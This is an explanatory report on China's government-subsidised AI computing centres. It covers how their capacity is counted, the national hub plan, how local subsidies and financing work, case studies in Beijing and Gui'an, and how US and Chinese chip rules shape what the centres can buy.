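# Government-subsidised compute centres in China and how they fund AI research

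## What China's state compute centres are and how their capacity is measured

A state compute centre in China is a data centre of artificial intelligence (AI) chips that a government body, a state-owned company or a public institution owns or controls. Official encouragement dates from 2020, when the central planning agency added AI computing centres to its list of "new infrastructure", according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. Cities and provinces have built such centres since then. A number of local governments also lower the price of computing time for companies, universities and state laboratories, whether on their own machines or a private operator's. They hope this will lead to AI research and an AI industry, which depends on how much computing the money buys. The official capacity figures give only a rough idea of that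 amount, because they add up peak speeds and mix public with private machines.

### What compute is and why anyone would subsidise it

Compute (in Chinese, *suanli*) is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, or the time they buy on it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets the official terms. Its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) treats national compute as the sum of general-purpose compute on ordinary processors, supercomputing for science, and "intelligent" compute on AI chips. AI chips, also called cards, are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Chinese officials call a data centre equipped mainly with these chips a *zhisuan zhongxin* (intelligent computing centre, or more plainly, AI computing centre).

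The large bills come from training. A language model is a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, or token, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats for trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less calculation per request but recurs with every user. To show the scale of training, CAICT cites OpenAI's GPT-4, which used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days, and Meta's Llama 3, which used about 16,000 newer H100 chips for 54 days.

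The usual unit for renting such capacity is the card-hour, one AI chip for one hour. GPT-4 comes to 60 million card-hours and Llama 3 to about 21 million. A card-hour on a fast chip is worth more than one on a slow chip, so the two totals are not directly comparable, and neither are rents. In September 2026 an A100 in the Yangtze River Delta cost 6.51 yuan an hour on average, according to SMM's *A100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 40,000*, a bulletin from the price-reporting agency Shanghai Metals Market. The agency's composite index, which covers a range of chips, stood at 16.188 yuan per card-hour at the end of that month, as SMM's *5090 short-term rental at 14,500, high long-term agreement at 10%* records. At the A100 rate, a run the size of GPT-4's would cost about 390 million yuan in rent alone, before salaries, data and failed attempts. (Large training jobs usually go by the server-month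 instead. The A100 rate corresponds to 37,500 yuan a month for a server with eight cards.)

CAICT judges that training a foundation model with a hundred billion parameters or more requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards. Adapting an existing, smaller model to a particular trade, known as fine-tuning, takes a much smaller centre, and CAICT estimates that this accounts for 90% of training cases. A city's own centre is best suited to this work.

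Even so, start-ups and university groups may find renting compute too expensive, which is the most obvious reason for a subsidy. In the 2023 plan, MIIT encouraged localities to offer affordable compute to small firms and research institutes. Xinhua (2026) reported that a campaign for small firms was still on the ministry's agenda in July 2026. Local governments also expect benefits that a commercial operator could not collect through rental fees, such as new companies, trained engineers and higher output in other industries.

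CAICT tried to measure the wider benefit in its *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a separate study of the compute economy. Across 336 cities from 2017 to 2022, 1% more compute was associated with about 0.04% more GDP, after controlling for population, investment, trade and other factors. In poorer cities, the gain did not cover the cost of the machines. The study is weak evidence for the value of any particular AI centre. Prosperous cities attract data centres, so some of the causation probably runs from GDP to compute. The data also stop in 2022, before the boom (MIIT's target for the whole of 2023 was 30 intelligent computing centres).

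### From one chip to a headline figure

Chip makers rate speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18. MIIT estimated in 2023 that one EFLOPS equals the combined speed of about two million ordinary laptops.

A capacity figure depends on the number format as well as the prefix. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP32 in 32. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but calculations faster, so the same chip performs at least twice as many operations a second in FP16 as in FP32. AI training works with less precise numbers, which is why Chinese AI totals usually count FP16 operations.

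SMM lists Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, as "752T", meaning 752 trillion operations a second, without giving the number format. At that speed, the 384 Ascend chips in Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD total 289 PFLOPS. Huawei advertises a round 300 PFLOPS, a figure that appears in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). A centre with 10,000 of these cards could announce 7.5 EFLOPS by multiplying the card count by the data-sheet speed, without running a program.

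The peak speed on the data sheet is what the chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were calculating at every instant. In real training, the cards spend part of their time loading data, exchanging results and waiting for the scheduler. Engineers call the fraction of the peak that a training job achieves model FLOPS utilisation. CAICT found it generally low in Chinese clusters, with 40–50% counting as good, so the 300-PFLOPS machine would deliver 120 to 150 PFLOPS if it were run well. Even with a first-rate network, a large cluster reaches only a little over 90% of the speed predicted by scaling up a single server's performance, and a poor network increases the loss. The headline capacity also counts cards that have no customer, at their full peak speed.

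US-led export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. They have made the best Nvidia cards hard to import. Such cards sell in China for several times the foreign price, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), a commentary by a Shanghai academic in the business daily Yicai.

### Who runs the centres

Guo follows a 2025 CAICT classification that sorts operators into four types, and gives market shares for three of them: telecom carriers (28%), public cloud firms (25%) and compute service firms (22%). The fourth type, local state platforms, holds the other 25% if the four types cover the whole market. Guo does not specify whether "market" means revenue or capacity, so these percentages can't reliably be converted into EFLOPS.

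The carriers are China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which the central government controls. China Mobile's centre in Harbin has a single cluster of 6.93 EFLOPS. The cloud firms include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud. Compute service firms build or lease data centres and rent out the machines. Some are large and profitable, but many are small and losing money. A local state platform is a company that a city, county or province owns and uses to run a compute centre.

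A state compute centre is one the state owns, so the category includes the centres of the telecom carriers, local government platforms, universities and state laboratories. By Guo's shares, these would make up a little over half the market. Chinese analysts often use a narrower definition. When CAICT says that state-led centres need to become more useful, it means those under local governments and their platforms, not those of carriers such as China Mobile.

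Some centres do not fit neatly into the state category. China Telecom, a central state company with private shareholders, put more than 2 billion yuan into the Poyang Lake centre, the first provincial-level AI computing hub in Jiangxi, according to *从“云计算”到“云智算”* (2025), a review of the industry. Longyou, a county in Zhejiang, has a public compute service centre that is under a county-owned company but is largely a broker. According to CAICT, the company draws on machines in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Guangdong and Zhejiang, with a combined capacity of over 100 PFLOPS, so that the county need not risk building a large data centre of its own.

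In Pinghu, also in Zhejiang, the big site belongs by contrast to a private company, Range. CAICT's 2025 account put its capacity at 49 EFLOPS, more than a hundred times the 0.4 EFLOPS of the centre that opened in Wuhan in 2021. The city helps to cut the price of the site's compute, so public money reaches many users through machines that no government owns.

Funding announcements also need careful reading. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that the state planning agency expects the national integrated computing network to attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in 2026–2030, mainly "social investment". The network is a plan to connect public and private data centres so that work can move to spare capacity. "Social investment" does not mean only private investment. According to a translator's note to MIIT's plan, the term covers all money from outside government budgets,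 including money from state-owned companies and state banks.

### The national totals

China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation at the end of June 2026, by Guo's count from ministry, CAICT and industry data. Of these, 52 have more than 10,000 cards each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026), so most are smaller. MIIT put the country's AI compute on the same date at 2,185 EFLOPS, measured at FP16 precision according to Xinhua.

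The latest figure, for the end of September, is 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year earlier. That equals the combined peak performance of roughly 3.4 million Ascend 910C cards. MIIT's operations-monitoring bureau published the figure on 24 November (ITHome, *我国前三季度数字产业收入 32.41 万亿元*). MIIT official Han Xia had given the same number six days earlier at a conference in Wuhan (United Daily News, *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展*, 2026).

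These totals include private capacity. MIIT relies for its monitoring on the China Computing Platform, a register on which, as CAICT explains, facilities across the country enter their details. Alibaba's clusters and Range's site count just as a city's own centre does. No official total isolates state-owned machines, and two published figures that might look like one are something else:

- The National Data Administration, the central agency for data policy, could send work to only 110 EFLOPS through its trial platform at the end of 2025, or 7% of the AI compute it counted then. The platform monitored 1,129 facilities, as Global Times (2026) reported.
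- A separate national platform for linking compute had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, by United Daily News' account, about 14% of the MIIT total.

Both measure how far machines are connected, whoever owns them.

Government bodies also give different figures. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, put capacity at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for June 2026, with nearly 90% of it in the eight hub regions of East Data, West Computing, the 2022 national data-centre programme. His total is about 10% above MIIT's for the same date. Hu's growth rate of 50.9% since the end of 2025 is consistent only with the National Data Administration's year-end total, so the Administration and MIIT seem to keep separate series.

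Older totals are harder to compare. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, but this is in FP32 and covers compute of every kind. Comparing it with the 1,590 EFLOPS for a year later suggests a nearly sixfold rise, but some of that comes from the change of unit. Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* repeats a similarly mismatched comparison from the *South China Morning Post*, that MIIT's March 2026 total is over 6,000 times China's total on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. The list ranks machines by their measured performance on a 64-bit test, and China has stopped submitting its best ones. Chen cites Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner, who points out that figures for AI compute are normally higher than those for general computing.

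| Date | AI compute, EFLOPS | Body that counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | CAICT | CAICT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | Global Times |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | Chen |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | Xinhua |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | Internet Info Agency |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | ITHome |

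The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, which Global Times reported as a projection of capacity. Guo treats the same figure as demand and subtracts the June count to get a shortage of about 17%. The subtraction does not show a shortage, because it compares a forecast for the whole year with a half-year count from a different source. The totals also combine chips from different makers that cannot easily share one training job. There may well be a shortage of good chips, and Guo's better evidence for it is that Nvidia and Huawei clusters are fully booked.

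### The three forms of support

Governments support this capacity in three ways. First, they help to build and run centres (a supply-side subsidy). Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, has a 2-billion-yuan fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure and had paid out 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). Elsewhere, subsidies cover up to half of a centre's power bill, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. Second, governments make rental cheaper for users (a demand-side subsidy), often through a compute voucher (*suanli quan*) that credits or refunds part of the price. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers, according to Lian (2026). Third, public institutions that have their own machines allocate them to researchers without a market price. One such institution is the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen,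 whose Cloud Brain II system serves tens of thousands of researchers, according to People's Daily's *中国の知能演算能力は世界トップレベル*. A user can benefit from several kinds of support at once. In Pinghu, the city pays part of the discount, the private centre lowers its price, and the intermediary service provider reduces its own charge.

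## How a centre is planned and paid for

A city that wants an AI computing centre needs a place in a government plan, permission to use the electricity, a site, a company to own the machines and a lot of money. The central government decides which regions count as hubs. Cities, districts and state-owned companies decide most of the rest, and their arrangements differ so much that there is no standard price for a state compute centre.

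### The eight hubs and the case for the west

National planning began with growth targets. The 2021–2023 action plan for data centres aimed for 20% growth a year, according to The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. The East Data, West Computing (*dongshu xisuan*) programme then set locations. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, and three other ministries approved a hub in Gansu in December 2021, according to Seetao (2026), an infrastructure news site. By 2022 the NDRC's map had eight hubs. Four surround big cities: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

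Officials justify the western hubs mainly by the cost and supply of power. In 2022 the east had 80% of China's compute and the west had 70% of the country's renewable energy, according to ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Chinese data centres used about 140 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, 31% more than the year before, and CAICT projects that their use could reach 400 billion by 2030, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025).

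The government wants data centres to take 80% of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Simeng Deng of the consultancy Rystad Energy adds that data centres can absorb solar and wind output that would otherwise go to waste. In Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar station began supplying a data centre base directly on 2 May 2026, according to Seetao's *Sending green electricity to the desert, computing power becomes low-carbon* (2026). The NDRC also presented the programme as regional policy, on the theory that sending data west would attract capital, skilled people and industry there.

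ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* argues that electricity prices matter much less for AI than they seem to. It uses Aqib Zakaria's cost model of a 400-megawatt Chinese site over three years. Construction costs $2.4 billion, at $6 million per megawatt. After cooling and other equipment, the site has enough power for at most 520 of Huawei's 384-chip systems, which cost nearly $4.2 billion at $8 million each. Zakaria assumes that the chips are busy 60% of the time, so the site draws 240 megawatts on average. At about 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs some $350 million, or 5% of the total.

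The NDRC's 70% and ChinaTalk's 5% are compatible because the NDRC counts only operating costs. Electricity makes up about nine-tenths of those costs in Zakaria's model, where the others are small ($33 million for staff and a trivial sum for water). But operating costs are tiny compared with the price of the building and the chips, so a western site that paid a third less for power would save under 2% of the three-year total. Electricity's share depends somewhat on how long the chips last. Zakaria notes that they can outlive three years, and over six years with the same machines, electricity would be nearly 10% of the total. A separate cost model by the research group Epoch AI gives a similar share. In that model, a large site full of Nvidia servers costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, and a megawatt drawn all year at Zakaria's Chinese price costs about $0.5 million, or 6% of that.

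ChinaTalk argues that companies mostly build data centres near their customers and engineers, as one would expect if cheap power matters this little. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu lead CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces by data-centre capacity, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, then Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. ChinaTalk describes the pattern as exurban, with Beijing spilling over into Hebei and Shanghai into its neighbours. It notes that north, east and south China had 87.5% of data-centre staff in 2021. It also cites a March 2026 report in a newspaper under MIIT, which found that many eastern firms were reluctant to move their work west because of the delay in sending data so far, and that some western hubs still had mainly general-purpose machines.

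Two of the four remote hubs rank in the top five, so the west has hardly been left out, although a ranking doesn't show how far apart the provinces are. The official figure that nearly 90% of compute lies in the hub regions is not evidence of a move west, because those regions include Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Beijing plans both large clusters in neighbouring Hebei and Tianjin, with telecom operators and internet firms, and supply corridors from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai, according to China Daily (2026).

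### From a local target to an operator

Cities and provinces set their own capacity targets. In March 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission set a goal of 200 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2027, with more than 70% of it on technology under Chinese control. Beijing is aiming for about the same total by then. It had 82 EFLOPS in mid-2026, after adding 22 in six months, and wants to pass 130 by the end of December, according to Deng's *China, long seen as the world's factory* (2026). Its 2024–27 plan also calls for merging scattered centres into large clusters, according to China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*.

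An individual project then has to get through the local bureaucracy. Shijingshan, a district in western Beijing, is building an AI computing park, and its tender notice shows the steps. The district's economy and information technology bureau cleared the project in 2025 through filing, the lighter route for company investments in China, in which the company registers the project and officials do not judge its commercial merits. A project company owns the park, and local state-owned enterprises provide all the money from their own funds. The company invited builders to qualify for a contract of about 80 million yuan to construct a building of some 20,800 square metres in 720 days. The contract covers work from the foundations to the wiring and ventilation, but not AI chips, which usually cost far more than the building.

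Large projects in China must also pass an energy-conservation review before construction starts, which lets the authorities refuse or shrink a data centre that would use a lot of power. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform checks compliance in the city. Its random inspections in the last quarter of 2025 included the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan district and the extension of a China Unicom communications hub, and it found no violation at either.

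Local governments also supply the land. Urban land in China belongs to the state, so a developer buys the right to use it for a fixed term. In May 2026 the company Zhichuang Blueprint obtained such a right in Qingyang, the data-centre cluster of the Gansu hub, and began construction immediately.

Local governments differ most in whom they choose to own and operate a centre. Some keep both roles within the state. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, pooled resources from state-owned enterprises and worked with China Unicom on a public centre of 1,000 PFLOPS, with a commercial one of 2,000 PFLOPS to follow, according to Beijing E-Town (2023). Shijingshan, by contrast, left its first 200 PFLOPS to a company, Bosu Technology, which owns the centre and runs it "in a market-oriented way", according to Shijingshan District Government's *Shijingshan District's First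 200-Petaflop Computing Power Put into Use* (2024).

Owner and operator can also be different companies. Tang reported in *Nyocor to Spend USD64 Million on AI Computing Power Center* that Nyocor, a developer of renewable power stations, planned to spend 451 million yuan on a 5,000-PFLOPS centre in Changji, Xinjiang, and another 1.5 million on 15% of the company that would operate it. The price of that stake values the whole operating company at 10 million yuan, about a forty-fifth of the cost of the centre. If customers do not come, Nyocor could lose far more than the operator. A local government that owns a centre and hires an operator with little capital is in the same position.

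### Paying for construction

The owner normally combines its own capital with bank loans, and supply-side subsidies reduce the cost of one or the other. Shanghai and Hangzhou have unusually clear rules for these subsidies.

In July 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission offered construction support of up to 10% to projects that deploy domestically controlled AI compute. The grant goes to the builder and encourages the use of Chinese chips, which bring their own costs.

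Hangzhou lowers the cost of borrowing instead. Under measures that the city government issued in July 2024, valid until the end of 2027, a project qualifies if it is new, fits the city's own layout for compute facilities and costs at least 50 million yuan. Partner banks lend at a preferential rate, and the city refunds up to 1.5 percentage points of interest. The refund may not exceed half of the interest that the firm pays, or 10 million yuan per firm per year. So the maximum refund is the smallest of these three amounts:

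- 1.5% of the loan
- half of the year's interest
- 10 million yuan

Suppose a centre costs 250 million yuan and its owner borrows 200 million of this at 3.5%. Interest in the first year is 7 million yuan. The 1.5 points are worth 3 million, which is below both of the other limits, so the owner pays 4 million, as if the bank had charged 2%. If the owner spreads the cost of the centre evenly over five years, at 50 million a year, the refund cuts its capital cost in the first year from 57 million to 54 million yuan, or about 5%. The effect changes with the size of the loan and the bank's rate:

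| Loan (million yuan) | Bank's rate | Interest a year (million yuan) | Maximum refund (million yuan) | Limit that applies | Rate after refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 4.8 | 2.4 | Half the interest | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 35.0 | 10.0 | 10 million per firm | 2.5% |

The 10-million-yuan ceiling applies once a firm's loans pass about 667 million yuan, so the scheme helps small and medium-sized centres most in proportion to their size. Shanghai's grant could be worth more. If the 10% applies to the whole investment, the same 250-million-yuan centre would receive 25 million yuan, or 5 million a year over five years, and the yearly payment wouldn't fall as the owner repaid its loan. All these figures are maximums, and the cities may pay less.

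Hangzhou also encourages banks to accept servers as collateral, though servers are poorer collateral than property because they can lose most of their value within a few years. The city helps suitable projects apply for policy-bank finance or issue real estate investment trusts, which sell investors a share of a finished facility's income. A trust needs a centre that already earns rent, so it helps owners recover their money from successful centres but not from empty ones.

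Cheap land and power are harder to value. A local government that sells a site below its market price subsidises the buyer without paying out money, so the amount need not appear in its spending. Jiujiang offers awards for electricity use on top of its infrastructure fund, according to Zhang and Xu. These discounts often depend on the type of chip in the centre.

### The Beijing AI Public Computing Platform

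In May 2023 Beijing's government published a plan to pool computing resources for AI and called on the big cloud companies to make capacity available to research bodies and firms in the city. Work on the city's best-known municipal centre began at Shangzhuang, in the north-west, on 15 September. It opened a little over three months later, in the last week of December, with 500 PFLOPS of computing capacity.

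The next target was 1,500 PFLOPS in early 2024. The platform reached 3,500 PFLOPS that March, and on 2 March 2025 it announced that it had passed 10,000 PFLOPS (10 EFLOPS), according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). That equals the peak speed of about 13,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C cards. If the platform has not grown since, it would provide roughly an eighth of the 82 EFLOPS that the city counted in mid-2026.

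Reports of the opening disagree about the operator. TechNode's *Beijing demos public AI platform as demand mounts for computing power* (2023) names Beijing Energy International, a power company listed in Hong Kong, as builder and operator. South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches state-backed AI platform to meet country's rising demand* names Beijing Energy Holding, the controlling shareholder of Beijing Energy International according to the latter's *Annual Report 2025*. The city controls both companies, because its state-assets commission put all of its shares in the parent group into a capital company that the city owns, according to that company's 2023 accounts. If the listed subsidiary is the owner, other shareholders, including a city investment group from Qingdao, share the risk.

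The city announced the 2025 expansion without disclosing the construction cost, the source of the funds or the price per card-hour. The energy group may well have financed it on its own balance sheet, as the state enterprises in Shijingshan did, but this is a guess. Data Center Dynamics' *New public AI computing platform launched in Beijing* reported the only hint about price, the group's promise of "inclusive" computing services. In Chinese policy language the word usually means affordable, without specifying a price.

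It is also unclear who uses the cluster. The group said in 2023 that the platform was for universities, research institutes and smaller firms that could not get enough compute. At the opening it signed cooperation agreements with Alibaba Cloud, the server maker Sugon and the start-up Zhipu AI, on matters from green energy to cloud services, but these agreements do not show that the companies are customers. The city says the cluster completes over 99% of its training tasks in a year, but that figure measures reliability, and a cluster could reach it with very few tasks.

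### Gui'an

Government and companies divide the work differently in Gui'an New Area, in Guizhou. The province is also a hub, with a cool climate, renewable power and space. Its government has provided roads, sites and incentives and left much of the building to companies. Huawei's largest data centre is in Gui'an, and dozens of other centres have gone up across the province. Huawei has a cloud business that can fill its machines, so Gui'an did not have to find an operator for them or recruit the first customers. The public investment has added to Guizhou's debt burden, which is one of the heaviest in the country.

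In return, the area hoped for development. Residents told AFP in July 2026 that the main road was built because of the centres, that two universities have come since, and that villagers now find work close to home. AFP acknowledges that reporters in China are unlikely to hear much open criticism of a central government policy, but the road and the universities do exist. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University doubts that data centres create many local jobs outside the centres themselves, and says the other industries that were hoped for have mostly not gathered around them so far.

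Researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese institute, note that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. This fits Stokols's view, since servers add to investment and output without employing many people. The evidence is weak, though, because data centres are only one part of a province's economy, and wages might have grown even more slowly without them.

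### Why officials build ahead of customers

Gui'an had Huawei as a large tenant, but local governments elsewhere have built centres with none in sight, partly because of how the system rewards officials. A mayor or county head answers to superiors who tend to judge performance by measurable results, above all growth and investment. Spending on a data centre enters the investment statistics as soon as construction begins, and officials can announce its capacity on the day it opens. It takes another year or two to find out whether anyone rents the cards. By then the official may have moved to another post, and any losses will be on the books of a state-owned company.

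Recent projects are at least consistent with this. In July 2026 the authorities in Dongguan, in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan data and computing park on a barren island in the small town of Shatian (Frank Chen, 2026, *Backlash vs boom*). Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai, has opened the first 15,000 PFLOPS of a 5-billion-yuan centre and intends to double that capacity. The first phase is 1.5 times as large as the Beijing platform was in March 2025. CAICT has found that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and it wants local-government centres to become more useful.

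Some officials may also build early in good faith, because they believed the NDRC when it told poorer regions that compute would bring them industry. Jiashan, which is near Shanghai, may find customers easily. But an optimistic official and one who wants a promotion will make the same decision, and little in the system would stop either of them. A mayor, unlike a private investor, does not lose his own money if the data centre he builds stays empty.

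As published, Shanghai's 10% grant and Hangzhou's interest refund do not depend on how much of the capacity customers use, although the detailed rules for applicants could add such a test. Haidian, the university district of Beijing, has proposed stricter terms for a small scheme. Under the draft, from the body that runs the district's science park, an operator chosen by open competition would receive up to 27 million yuan in advance for the first year to rent and run compute for young companies and researchers. It would have to serve at least 30 projects or teams a year, help at least eight firms to grow and report every quarter on who used the machines. The district would decide on funding for the second and third years only after reviewing the first.

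## Choosing the chips: imported hardware, domestic hardware and state rules

In Zakaria's model of a large Chinese site, the chips make up about 60% of the three-year cost, so a centre's owner risks more money on them than on the land, building and power together. The owner can try to buy from Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers already know how to use, or from a Chinese maker such as Huawei, Cambricon or Hygon. Nvidia's chips are faster and easier to rent out, but they are hard to get, and a centre built with public money may not be allowed to install them. Domestic chips come with subsidies, but some brands have very few customers.

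### Speed, memory and connections

The H200, released at the end of 2023, is the best Nvidia chip that the US government licenses for sale in China. Huawei's closest equivalent is the Ascend 950DT, its new chip for training models and generating text. The first cluster built on the 950DT started work in November 2026 and cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). These specifications come mainly from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*:

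| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Release | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
| Peak speed in FP8 (8-bit numbers) | About 2 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 141 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB a second | 4.0 TB a second |
| Links to other chips | 0.9 TB a second | 2 TB a second |

Tom's Hardware gives the H200's speed as 4 PFLOPS, which seems to include sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero and that few training jobs can use. US export law provides a way to check this figure because it rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H200s. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, or 2 PFLOPS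 in FP8. Huawei's chip, which came three years later, therefore has about half the H200's peak speed.

The gap is smaller when the chips generate text. To produce each token, a card must read the parameters in its memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. With 100 GB of parameters on each card, an H200 could read them 48 times a second and a 950DT 40 times. The 950PR, a related chip that Huawei released early in 2026, has only 1.6 TB a second of bandwidth and could read them 16 times a second.

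Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. A large model does not fit on one card, so the cards must exchange results throughout training, and Huawei's links are more than twice as fast as the H200's. Its largest planned system of this generation, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, would join 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, with the combined peak speed of about 4,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that the version Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 cards, but could not establish which size customers are using. Guo warns that this approach takes several times as many servers and as much floor space, with correspondingly higher rent and power bills.

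The new chip may also look worse in official statistics, which count FP16 operations. A chip usually performs half as many FP16 operations per second as FP8 operations, so a 950DT would count as about 0.5 PFLOPS. SMM lists the older Ascend 910C at 0.75 PFLOPS, probably in FP16. A city that replaced its old cards with new ones could therefore report a fall in capacity even if the new cards did more work.

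### Price and resale value

Chinese companies ordered Nvidia H200s in January 2026 at about $27,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Zakaria gives a price of $8 million for a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or about $20,800 per chip. Both chips cost almost the same for their peak FP16 speed, at $27 to $28 per trillion operations a second. But the Huawei price covers a complete system with its network, while the Nvidia price is for the chip alone, so Huawei is cheaper at list prices.

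Newer Nvidia chips reach China only through smugglers. In October 2026, a rack of B300s cost about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million in China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Resale value matters as much to an owner as the purchase price. Guo reports that the market values some high-end cards at 70% of their original price after five years. At that rate, a card bought for 100,000 yuan costs its owner 30,000 yuan, while one with no resale value costs the full 100,000. An unpopular chip would have to be extremely cheap to make up the difference.

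### What the United States allows

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and later extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had modified for Chinese buyers, such as the H800. Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell (which includes the B300) and Rubin, remain barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding licences for the H200, which belongs to the earlier Hopper generation, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

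Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for these sales. Nvidia's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers for domestic use. A third party must test the chips in the US, buyers must screen their own customers, and chips that pass through the US on their way to China incur a 25% tariff. On these terms Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Chinese centres may still legally apply for H200s, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them to China. She did not give a reason or say whether shipments would resume.

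Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits this, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media. It also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-owned buyers.

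Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". It may still help some state centres, because developers who lose capacity in Malaysia will probably look for it in China, though only on chips that can do the same work. The rule also gives chip factories abroad fewer ways to accept advanced designs from companies in restricted countries, so Chinese chip designers will depend even more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

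### What Chinese officials allow

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Owners of projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would judge more advanced projects case by case (Thubron, *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*). At least one project in a north-western province, planned around Nvidia chips, stopped before construction began. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country or only some provinces.

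Further restrictions in 2026 also covered private companies. In January, officials told technology firms not to buy H200s unless necessary and told customs officers to keep the chips out. Officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities. The first H200s arrived in August, under import licences that China grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The buyers were Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express.

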